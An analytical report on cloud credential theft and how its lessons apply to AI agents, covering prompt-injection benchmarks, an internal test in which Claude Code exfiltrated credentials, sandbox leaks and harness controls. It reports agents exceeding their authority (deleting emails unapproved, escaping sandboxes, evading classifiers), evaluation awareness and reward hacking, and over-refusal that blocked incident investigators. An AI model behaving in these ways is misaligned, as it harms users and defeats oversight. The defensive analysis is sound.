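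Even a good allowlist does not fully solve the confused deputy problem. Suppose a web application is on the list because it needs cloud credentials for its normal work. If it has an SSRF flaw, the forged request comes from an approved program, and the helper would presumably sign it. Microsoft's protocol is most useful when the vulnerable program does not need credentials, like Pandoc in the case that Wiz found. IMDSv2 complements it because it also helps when the program does need them, provided the attacker cannot control the program's requests well enough to get a token.

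Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* lists encrypted connections to the metadata service as a preview feature for Shielded VMs, which have extra protection against tampering. A program uses a certificate to prove that it is on the right machine, and the certificate is valid for seven days, according to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*. But Google Cloud lets every program on the machine read that certificate so that they can all still reach the service, which means malicious code can read it too. The older unencrypted endpoint also remains available, so an attacker who can use it doesn't need to attack the encrypted one.

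### Making stolen credentials useless elsewhere

Some thefts may still succeed, so it makes sense to limit what a thief can do with the credentials. Cloud services accept commands over the public internet, so stolen credentials normally work from anywhere. A data perimeter is a set of rules that makes the cloud provider reject requests from unexpected accounts or networks, even when the credentials are valid and have the right permissions.

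Tafani-Dereeper gives three examples. A company can set a storage bucket to accept requests only from approved identities in one part of its network. It can restrict a role to the network where the role's machine runs. It can also block machines in a given network from writing to any buckets but its own, even if their permissions allow more, which makes it harder to copy data to an attacker's account.

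Capital One could have created a perimeter of this kind by restricting the firewall's role to the bank's own network. This would have worked even with IMDSv1, and even if nobody knew about the firewall error.

Datadog (2025) called data perimeters an advanced practice and found that 40% of organisations used them. A year later the figure was 55%. In 2024 Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist quoted in Datadog's report, had predicted that enforcement of IMDSv2 would soon level off and that companies would turn to data perimeters instead. Use of data perimeters has grown as he predicted, but his prediction about IMDSv2 looks premature, since enforcement rose from 32% to about half in the following year.

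The 55% needs some care, because it includes organisations with very limited perimeters. Datadog counted an organisation if even one of its policies contained one of the relevant conditions, so a single protected bucket was enough. The methods that organisations used suggest that many perimeters are small:

| Where the rule applies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual storage buckets | 33% | 47% |
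| Private connections between a network and Amazon's services | 13% | 19% |
| Identities across many accounts | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resources across many accounts | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Rules on individual buckets can work very well, but somebody has to remember to add them to each new bucket. Rules that cover many accounts avoid this problem but remain rare. They are also riskier to introduce, because a mistake can cut off legitimate software across the company.

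A perimeter does little to stop an attacker who runs malicious code on the machine itself, because the code's commands come from the expected network with the expected credentials. The code can then read whatever the machine's role can read. In Datadog's 2024 survey, 17.6% of Amazon machines had excessive access to data, such as permission to list and read every storage bucket in the account. Only narrower permissions would reduce what such an attacker can read.

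## How far does the cloud record apply to AI agents?

The history of server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a good guide to limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do, but a poorer one to preventing the hijacking. Narrow permissions and limits on outgoing traffic work as well on an agent as on a server. Session tokens and patches are much less useful for agents, because many agents can run code and have to read text from strangers. Agents also sometimes exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them.

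### What a vulnerable server and an injected agent have in common

In both cases an outsider supplies some text, such as a web address sent to the server or a hidden line on a page that the agent reads. The program acts on that text with authority that the outsider lacks. A storage service that receives the resulting request finds the credentials valid and returns the data, and nothing in the request shows that an outsider prompted it.

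Investigators face the same problem afterwards. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* is a detection rule for credentials stolen from AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. Amazon's logs record a thief's commands under the agent's identity, so the rule flags calls to services the agent has never used before. This is a sensible test on AgentCore, where agents normally use only a few Amazon services. It would be less useful for an agent with varied duties, which would often have good reasons to call a new service.

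The old attack can now reach AI services too. AWS describes an intruder who used an SSRF flaw in a web application to take the server's credentials from IMDSv1. As at Capital One, the stolen credentials made the rest of the intrusion possible, including activity in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models.

### An agent with a shell is ordinary software

A server with an SSRF flaw can usually send only a narrow kind of request. IMDSv2 relies on this by requiring a two-step exchange, first to get a token and then to use it. Whether this protection works for an agent depends on the agent's tools. If its only tool fetches pages with plain requests, the token requirement should work about as well as it does for the vulnerable server. If the agent has a shell, it can do whatever other software on the machine can do, including getting a token.

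Amazon acknowledges this in *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the microVM" can obtain the credentials of the agent's role. A microVM is a small virtual machine, and AgentCore gives one to each user session. So the closest precedent for an agent with a shell is probably the Shai-Hulud malware, which Amazon never designed IMDSv2 to stop.

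This covers a large share of useful agents. A coding agent that cannot run code cannot test its own work, so removing the shell is often unrealistic.

### Reading untrusted text is part of the job

The owner of a vulnerable server can remove a particular flaw by installing a fix. But nobody has a comparable fix for prompt injection, and an agent that screens CVs or answers email has to read text from people its owner does not trust.

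Developers can make a model more resistant, but it is hard to know how long the improvement will last. AWS notes that models are probabilistic, so rerunning old tests after each change, the usual practice, is necessary but insufficient. A model update, a revised prompt or a new tool can alter the model's behaviour. AWS therefore advises organisations to keep testing agents after deployment. With the database tool Adminer, by contrast, an owner could install the update, repeat the forged request once and be fairly sure of the result.

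Patching still works on the ordinary software around the model. Two flaws in the Python software development kit (SDK) that developers use to build on AgentCore illustrate this. A helper in the SDK that installed software packages in a sandbox did not check package names strictly enough, so an outsider who could influence a name could run commands there, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*.

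The original check refused a short list of characters. Amazon replaced it with an allowlist in April 2026, but the allowlist was too loose, and the security firm BeyondTrust got past it. A second fix in July made the system treat each package name as text, never as part of a command (Smith, 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took*). Programmers use essentially the same remedy against SQL injection, but language models lack it. Amazon also told customers not to give the helper package names that come from a model or an untrusted source.

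The sandbox's isolation held throughout. An attacker could get credentials only if the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, and the damage then depended on what the role allowed. BeyondTrust recommends not attaching a role unless the code needs one.

### Overstepping without an attacker

SSRF always involves an attacker, but an agent may exceed its limits simply because extra access looks useful for its task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this authorization drift, defined as an agent expanding its effective access while pursuing the user's goal, with no outside instruction to do so. The limits can concern data, tools, the scope of the task or how long permission lasts. The study covers 25,207 test runs with 13 models and detects drift using fixed rules rather than another model's judgment.

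How often this happens is uncertain. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting beyond their authority in 19.2% of test runs. Such rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. For example, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a test called AuthorizationBench. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), the test's 286 tasks come from 44 real cases of agents overstepping, so they are realistic but not a sample of ordinary office work.

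The limits of a user's permission can also be unclear. In a validation sample for AuthorizationBench, the automated judge and a human agreed 97% of the time on whether an agent had overstepped. One disagreement arose because the judge accepted something as within scope that the human did not. If careful reviewers can disagree about this afterwards, agents will probably get some cases wrong too.

Misunderstanding is only part of the problem, because an agent can apparently recognise that it should ask for permission and still act without asking. *DelegationBench* finds that models ask less often when they act than their own judgements suggest they should.

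SmarterArticles also recounts a real case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails without her approval. The agent had apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

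A login that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented this. However, Yue presumably wanted the agent to delete some mail once she had agreed, so it would have needed permission to delete. A mail service cannot tell from a valid login whether the owner has approved a deletion yet. The cloud record is little help with limits like this, which depend on what a person has said during the task. The harness would be a more natural place to enforce them.

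### Which lessons carry over?

| Lesson from the cloud | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|
| Keep credentials out of reach | Yes, and it matters more if the agent can run code |
| Give each role narrow permissions | Yes, but it is harder to know what an agent will need |
| Restrict outgoing traffic | Yes, but less so if the agent needs the open web |
| Make the safe setting the default | Yes |
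| Require a session token | Mainly for agents that can send only simple requests |
| Patch the flaw | For the software around the model, but not for prompt injection |
| Watch for unusual activity | Partly, because an agent's normal activity may vary a lot |

The top four lessons apply to AI agents because they do not depend on why a program misbehaves. Denying a role access to customer records protects them from a forged request, an agent hijacked by prompt injection, and an agent that goes too far in trying to help.

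Narrowing the role takes more work with an agent, though. A web application tends to make the same few calls every day, so its owner can use the logs to find and remove unused permissions. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and its next task may need permissions it has never used before. If the owner grants every permission the agent might need, the role will be broad again.

A useful upper limit from AWS is that an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can call on the agent. If anyone on the internet can talk to the agent, its role should allow only what the owner would allow a stranger. This is close to the rule David C passed on, but the owner applies it in advance and the cloud service enforces it, so it does not rely on the harness lowering the agent's privileges at the right moment.

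The same page has a section on preventing confused deputies, but the deputy there is Amazon's own service, not the agent. The section tells owners to limit which AgentCore resources can take on a role, so that nobody can trick the service into using the role for someone else. An injected agent passes this check because it is one of the resources that is supposed to have the role.

### Credentials within reach on AgentCore

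AgentCore has strong isolation between sessions. It destroys each session's microVM and clears its memory when the session ends, and the 2026 reports do not describe anyone breaking out of one. The weakness was what an attacker could take from inside a microVM.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, reports findings that Zenity Labs, a security research group, published on 8 October 2026. Anyone who could chat with a public AgentCore agent had been able to obtain the agent's credentials, which also worked outside Amazon's platform. Their default role gave access to AgentCore resources throughout the customer's account in that region (one of the areas into which Amazon divides its cloud), so an intruder could reach other agents' source code, private conversations and stored keys. A role limited to one agent would have confined the damage to that agent.

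The default role also allowed changes to other agents' long-term memory. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but a false memory written with them can keep influencing an agent. After a theft, an owner who replaced the credentials would therefore also have had to check the agents' memories, a step the earlier server breaches did not require.

Zenity's account of Amazon's response runs as follows:

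- **25 December 2025:** Zenity reported that it could obtain the credentials.
- **12 January 2026:** Zenity reported that the default role was too broad.
- **14 February:** Amazon made the token version of the metadata service standard for newly deployed agents.
- **12 April:** Amazon closed the first report as "informative".
- **22 June:** Zenity found the default role's permissions unchanged.
- **29 September:** Zenity found the role much narrower. It no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read private conversations or open the store of secrets.

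Amazon began requiring the token 51 days after Zenity's first report and narrowed the role between 161 and 260 days after the second. The narrower role was probably the more valuable change, since a token does little against an agent that can run code. The token is still worth having for simpler agents. In its check *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime*, the security firm Trend Micro tells customers to confirm that their agents require it. Amazon may have taken longer to narrow the role because customers' agents could have come to depend on its permissions, the same difficulty that slowed the retirement of IMDSv1.

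Amazon did not accept that this was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". The documentation partly supports this. AWS says that code in the microVM can get the role's credentials, and tells customers not to use the permissions that AgentCore's command-line tool generates in production, because they are too broad. It also says that Amazon's ready-made harness provides no extra layer of security between the caller and the microVM.

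This is a fair defence of the metadata service, which has to give credentials to software on the machine to be useful, but a weak one of the broad default role. IMDSv1 also worked as documented, and most owners left it on for years. Many AgentCore customers are likely to keep the role they are given, so Amazon would probably protect more of them by narrowing the default than by adding another warning.

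### Leaks from Vercel's and Docker's sandboxes

Two other platforms had the right kind of control but left a gap in it.

Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in isolation, lets developers list the outside servers that the code may contact. The security startup AIR found that data could still reach an unapproved server through an approved one, because the filter checked only the sandbox's direct connections. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that there was no fix as of 13 October 2026, and that AIR said Vercel did not yet know how to make one.

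Docker promises that its Sandboxes product keeps a developer's keys for services such as GitHub out of the sandbox where the agent runs. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that after a developer had approved a third-party agent kit (a packaged configuration) once, a later update to the kit could send the real keys to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

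Both cases weaken the assumption that a limit outside the model and the harness will hold, although neither is evidence of a theft. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the Vercel flaw, but could not rule this out. An external limit does not depend on the agent's good behaviour, but it can fail if its own code is flawed or if nobody thought of a particular route out. MLflow's address check, which missed redirects, had a similar gap.

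The two flaws also call for different precautions. With Docker, requiring a new approval for each significant change would have given the developer a chance to notice the problem, although people who approve many updates tend to stop reading them. With Vercel, the surest protection is to keep secrets out of the sandbox, because an agent cannot leak a key it can't access. In both cases, narrow permissions help if a key leaks.

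### Does AI change the fundamentals?

In its November 2026 survey, Datadog concludes that AI is changing "the speed and scale of cloud security, but not its fundamentals". It argues that most of the danger comes from familiar weaknesses, such as exposed metadata and excessive permissions, and that AI helps people create these weaknesses and helps attackers find them.

Good evidence supports the part about scale. The median cloud service in Datadog's data had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog links the rise to new AI models that are good at finding flaws. Owners therefore have far more to patch and less chance of patching everything in time. The rise does not mean that software became four times worse, because the figure counts only flaws that somebody has reported. It also covers only outside libraries in applications that use one of Datadog's products.

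Defaults matter for AI services too. Microsoft's Azure automatically creates long-lived keys for its AI services, and 97% of organisations using those services leave this setting unchanged. On Amazon Bedrock, only 17% of organisations use the service's own long-lived keys. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Azure figure counts available keys whether or not anyone uses them, but a thief can still steal an unused key.

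AgentCore fits Datadog's view well. The entry route was new, because a conversation was enough to get in, but the other weaknesses were a metadata service and a broad role, much as at Capital One. The attackers can also be new. In the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents themselves used SSRF and metadata credentials.

Datadog's conclusion is less convincing for agents that overstep. Its data covers software versions, permissions and logins, and would not show whether a user had approved an action that the agent's credentials allowed. That approval was the only issue in the case of Yue's inbox. Datadog also sells cloud security products, so it has some interest in the view that customers need cloud security, although the cases here mostly support that view.

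Speed is also a bigger change than Datadog's phrase suggests, because it weakens some controls more than others. Patching and monitoring depend on people reacting before an attacker finishes. They were often too slow in the earlier thefts, and they will do worse against agents that work faster and run continuously. Withholding a permission from a role works as well against a fast attacker as a slow one.

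## How far can a model be relied on to refuse?

Some limits depend on what a person intends or has agreed to, and a fixed permission cannot express them. A model can often judge intent and agreement from the conversation, and the best recent models resist most attempts to hijack them. But an attacker who can keep trying, or who gets a user to pass on the harmful request, still has a good chance of succeeding. Refusal makes harmful actions rarer, but it should not be the only protection for anything valuable.

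### How developers get a model to refuse

Learning to predict text does not teach a language model to refuse reliably, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. They show the model requests that it should decline, or have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it to make the preferred answers more likely. They can train it to resist prompt injection in the same way, using documents that contain planted instructions it should ignore.

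A system prompt can also make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, without changing the model itself. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's tests) for the September 2026 release, safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved the handling of harmful requests.

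Neither method gives the model a fixed rule. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones at random, so the model can refuse a request on one run and carry it out on the next. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code 61 prohibited requests, ten times each, including requests for malware and for software to monitor people without their consent. The model refused 90.3% of the time, so it did not refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs. Anthropic's products have further safeguards that this test left out. A request can also be unlike anything in the training examples, and nobody can test every request in advance.

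Refusal still has real advantages over the other controls. Training goes wherever the model goes, including into products whose developers gave no thought to security. Most owners of Amazon machines left the old metadata service on because nobody changed a setting, but a customer cannot forget to switch on a model's training. (The system prompt is different, because a developer who builds a new product has to write one.)

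A model can also take the purpose of a request into account, which no network rule can do. It can then refuse only part of the request, while a firewall can only allow or block the whole exchange. When someone asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, it helped with the scene but left out the script of the call. The stated reason was that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

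### How often do injected instructions work?

The AI security firm Gray Swan runs Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark that measures how susceptible models are to prompt injection. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in this benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time when the attacker had a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adjust each one based on earlier results.

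This was a large improvement over Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the two tests are comparable, the single-attempt rate fell by a factor of nearly 50, but the 100-attempt rate fell by a factor of only about 11.

The figures for Fable 5.1 come from a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. In each, an attacker plants text to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The 1,804 attacks came from public competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked well across different models.

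| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The choice of model makes a big difference. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a success rate of 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The kind of work matters too. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where it operated a screen, 0.3% where it wrote code and none where it used other tools. VentureBeat reported a wider gap for the earlier Opus 4.6, with no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment but a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt on a graphical interface without safeguards.

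Anthropic has since released two more models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

All the attacks in the newer benchmark are fixed in advance, which makes models look safer than they are against an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan therefore also built Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. The company trained the latest version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. The right-hand columns of the table show the results with probes, which check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

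| Model (with extended reasoning) | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios breached | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the exact target, and 200 attempts give the defender many chances to notice. But the test has some realism, because an attacker can practise on a popular coding agent by buying a subscription. It is probably best to read 0.1% as the rate for known attacks, and the table above as what a well-resourced specialist might achieve.

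Sonnet 5 is cheaper and less capable than Opus 5, yet it did better here. More capable models are evidently not always better at resisting injection.

### What does 0.1% mean over a million exposures?

If a million agents each read one attack with a 0.1% chance of working, about 1,000 of them will do what the attacker wants. The 0.1% is rounded up from Fable 5.1's five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, which is 0.07%, or about 700 per million. With only five successes, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 230 to 1,640 per million.

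An exposure here means reading an attack as good as the ones in the benchmark. Most web pages and emails contain no attack. If one document in 10,000 carried such an attack, an agent that read a million documents would meet 100 attacks and have about a 10% chance of falling for at least one. That risk may be acceptable to a single careful user, but a provider with many millions of users should expect attacks to succeed regularly.

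The simplest way to estimate the risk from repeated attempts is to treat them as independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p = 0.1% and k = 100, this gives 9.5%, but the measured figure for Opus 4.7 was 5–6%. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives 99%, but the measured figure was 63%. The formula probably overestimates the risk because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular agent is.

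Failures also cluster across users, because the same training protects every copy of a model. An attack that defeats one copy has a good chance against the rest. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Thieves of cloud credentials had to find machines with a particular flaw, but a flaw in a popular model affects everyone who uses it.

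### The employee who pasted a prompt

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's own staff by sending an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one of the setup steps asked Claude Code to read the employee's stored Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address.

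The employee ran it. When the prompt was repeated 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of them.

This rate is compatible with the 0.1% figure because the two measure different things. In the benchmarks, the harmful instruction arrives in a web page or file, and the model can detect that it conflicts with what the user asked for. In this case, the instruction came from the user. Claude's defences against injection compare an action with the user's wishes, and as far as the model could tell, the employee had asked for exactly this. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

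That comparison may be a little generous. A careful contractor might have asked why a setup task needed to send secret keys to an unfamiliar address, and it is reasonable to want a model to ask too. But some legitimate tasks send credentials to another service. To tell whether this task was legitimate, the model would have needed to know whether the company trusted the address's owner, and nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to check.

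Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this theft, through egress controls on the outgoing message or limits that kept the credentials file out of the agent's reach. After the exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread so that they could tell if an agent picked up the text.

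Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* still warns developers that the model may follow instructions inside pasted text, and recommends marking such text as pasted. Marking would help when a user pastes in a document for the model to summarise. It would probably have helped less with the employee in February, who pasted the text because they wanted Claude to carry out the instructions in it.

### Is authority missing from the text?

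The February exercise fits the argument in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) that refusal is the wrong tool for agents. Chatbot developers adopted refusal to stop harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon. That harm is in the text itself, so a model can learn to recognise it from examples. Whether an action is harmful, however, depends on who allowed it. The same tool call to delete a user's account is fine if the system's owner asked for it but damaging if a stranger did.

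Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority that an action *a* uses and *A* for the authority the user granted. An action goes too far when auth(a) is not contained in *A*. They argue that *A* is a fact about the surrounding system and is missing from the text the model reads, as is the true source of an instruction. Training can therefore teach only surface signs of danger, such as suspicious words. They want a good action to pass three tests:

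- **Competence:** it does what the user wanted.
- **Restraint:** it stays within the authority the user granted.
- **Resistance:** it does not obey an attacker.

The usual benchmarks measure how often a model refuses malicious requests and complies with benign ones, but not whether it uses more access than a task needs. If two agents tidy a folder as asked, one using a tool limited to that folder and the other using a tool with access to the whole account, both get full marks.

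Their evidence comes from three earlier studies:

- Models trained to detect injections in single prompts learned superficial cues. Adding one word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%.
- In agents that take many steps, models with this training failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the same models without it. They were also easier to fool with attacks that avoided the expected words. In one test, a planted request presented the deletion of an account as a product demonstration. The original model refused, but the trained one carried out such attacks 78% of the time.
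- Leading models with no special defence training, and no attacker present, kept to the least privilege needed in fewer than 15% of requests. Broad tools often require fewer details than narrow ones, which makes them the easier choice.

Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make actions safe. They want a separate mechanism to keep a record of the permissions the user granted and check each action against it. They suggest that developers could then remove defences from the model.

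The second study is a serious warning that more safety training can do harm. But the account-deletion case also counts against the theory. The original model refused, so the text must have contained enough for it to make the right choice. The request visibly came from retrieved material, and a demonstration does not normally require deleting a real account. The text only partly showed who had authority, but the model inferred the rest well enough.

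### Can context and better training fill the gap?

Developers can also state in the system prompt what an agent is authorized to do, for example that it may read the customer database but not change it, or that credentials must never leave the company. With a rule like that, Claude would at least have had something to notice in February. The claim that authority is absent from what a model reads is therefore true of many deployments, but not of language models in general.

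A model that is given the context may still fail to act on it. OpenClaw apparently lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait, and the models in *DelegationBench* asked for permission less often than they judged they should. If a developer can state a limit exactly enough to put it in the prompt, it is usually better to enforce it in code or permissions as well. The model is most useful for limits that are hard to state exactly, such as "don't delete anything she would miss".

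A second reply to Li and Zhao is that better training makes models attempt fewer harmful actions, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to exceed the boundaries it is given or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than its predecessors. In internal use, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These improvements would be hard to explain if action safety could not be trained at all.

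Progress has been uneven, though. Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection well but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some practice environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related misbehaviour spread to tasks outside those environments. The Mythos case is good evidence for Li and Zhao's narrower claim that training can make a model less safe. Anthropic has removed the environments from future training.

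Fewer attempts at forbidden actions do not necessarily mean less risk. If an agent tries them half as often but succeeds four times as often when it tries, it will complete twice as many. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Some Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

Behavioural tests may also make models look better than they are. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses signs that a model recognises a test and that this affects its behaviour. Anthropic looked for such signs in the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found them in 43% of the transcripts from its main behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction. Until someone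 measures that, good audit results deserve somewhat less weight.

Li and Zhao are right that training cannot provide a guarantee, and they make a good case for checking authority outside the model. But this does not justify removing the model's own defences, as they suggest, at least for the leading models. The damage in the second study came from particular defences that made models reject harmless work, whereas Anthropic's recent models resist most known attacks and still complete nearly all permitted tasks.

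### When refusals block legitimate work

Every refusal policy also blocks some legitimate requests. In the Claude Code test, Anthropic also tried 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests (90.7%) but helped with fewer of the permitted ones (96.9%). According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also turned away more legitimate ones. Better models can ease this trade-off. Mythos 5.1 refused nearly as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 while helping with 98.4% of the permitted ones.

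Providers add to these refusals with classifiers that screen requests for dangerous subjects. Most customers cannot switch the classifiers off, so in practice they come with the model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Fable 5.1's release, notes that, by Anthropic's account, these safeguards lowered the model's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

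The switch may also make hijacking easier. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier decided which model received each request and may have passed the more dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. In the benchmark of fixed attacks, the switch made no real difference. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers interact badly and says it is working on the problem.

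A more serious case occurred in July 2026, after AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company's investigators wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

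Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, the block was a foreseeable result of Anthropic's deliberate choice. The Stack quotes Anthropic's 30 June statement that its classifiers would also trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign". A strict setting is defensible for a model that can help attackers, but here it delayed the defenders while the intruding agents were already active.

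Li and Zhao's argument applies to this mistake too. A log of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an investigator or an attacker, and the safeguards could not reliably distinguish the two. An attacker could copy any explanation an investigator gave in the prompt, so only a check outside the conversation can establish who is asking. Organisations can now apply for less restricted access to Mythos through an Anthropic programme that verifies who they are.

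Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. An organisation that prefers a commercial model should apply for verified access early so that it doesn't have to wait for approval during a break-in.

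## What can the harness stop, and what does it miss?

A harness can block a harmful tool call that the model failed to refuse. It can also enforce limits that depend on the task, such as "wait until the user agrees", which network controls and credentials can't. Its usual checks miss a fair number of cases, because fixed rules can misclassify a request, people stop reading the approval prompts, and reviewing models misjudge what the user agreed to. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions stop nearly all prompt injection in tests, but so far they often fail to finish the user's task.

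### Fixed rules on tools and addresses

The simplest harness control is a rule in code about which tools may run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code at launch let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. A rule like this applies the same way every time, and text on a web page can't change it.

A rule that allows a general-purpose tool limits very little. Someone who lets the agent run Python without asking has allowed anything a Python program can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed a whole programming language, which it considers nearly the same thing.

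Rules about addresses have a different weakness, familiar to web developers who have tried to block server-side request forgery (SSRF). A filter must interpret a request exactly as its recipient will. If one piece of code checks an address and another sends the request, the request can end up somewhere that wasn't checked. The same address can be written in several ways, a name can point to a different machine a moment later, and a permitted site can redirect to a forbidden one, which is how MLflow's check failed. A harness that checks its agent's web fetches can fail in all of these ways. It is safer to check the actual destination at the moment of connection, and again after each redirect.

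File paths have the same problem. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside an approved folder can lead outside it. Anthropic therefore warns developers to work out where a link leads before checking the path. Shell commands are harder still to check, because a harmless-looking command can run a script that the agent wrote earlier. Checking only the command's text doesn't reveal what the script will do, which is a good reason to ask a person who might know.

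### Asking the user

Approval prompts leave the decision to the user, who knows what they wanted, but Claude Code's users approved about 93% of them. Anthropic's figure from August 2026 is 97%.

Most permission requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

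These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding a real database may well do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and most still approved the command.

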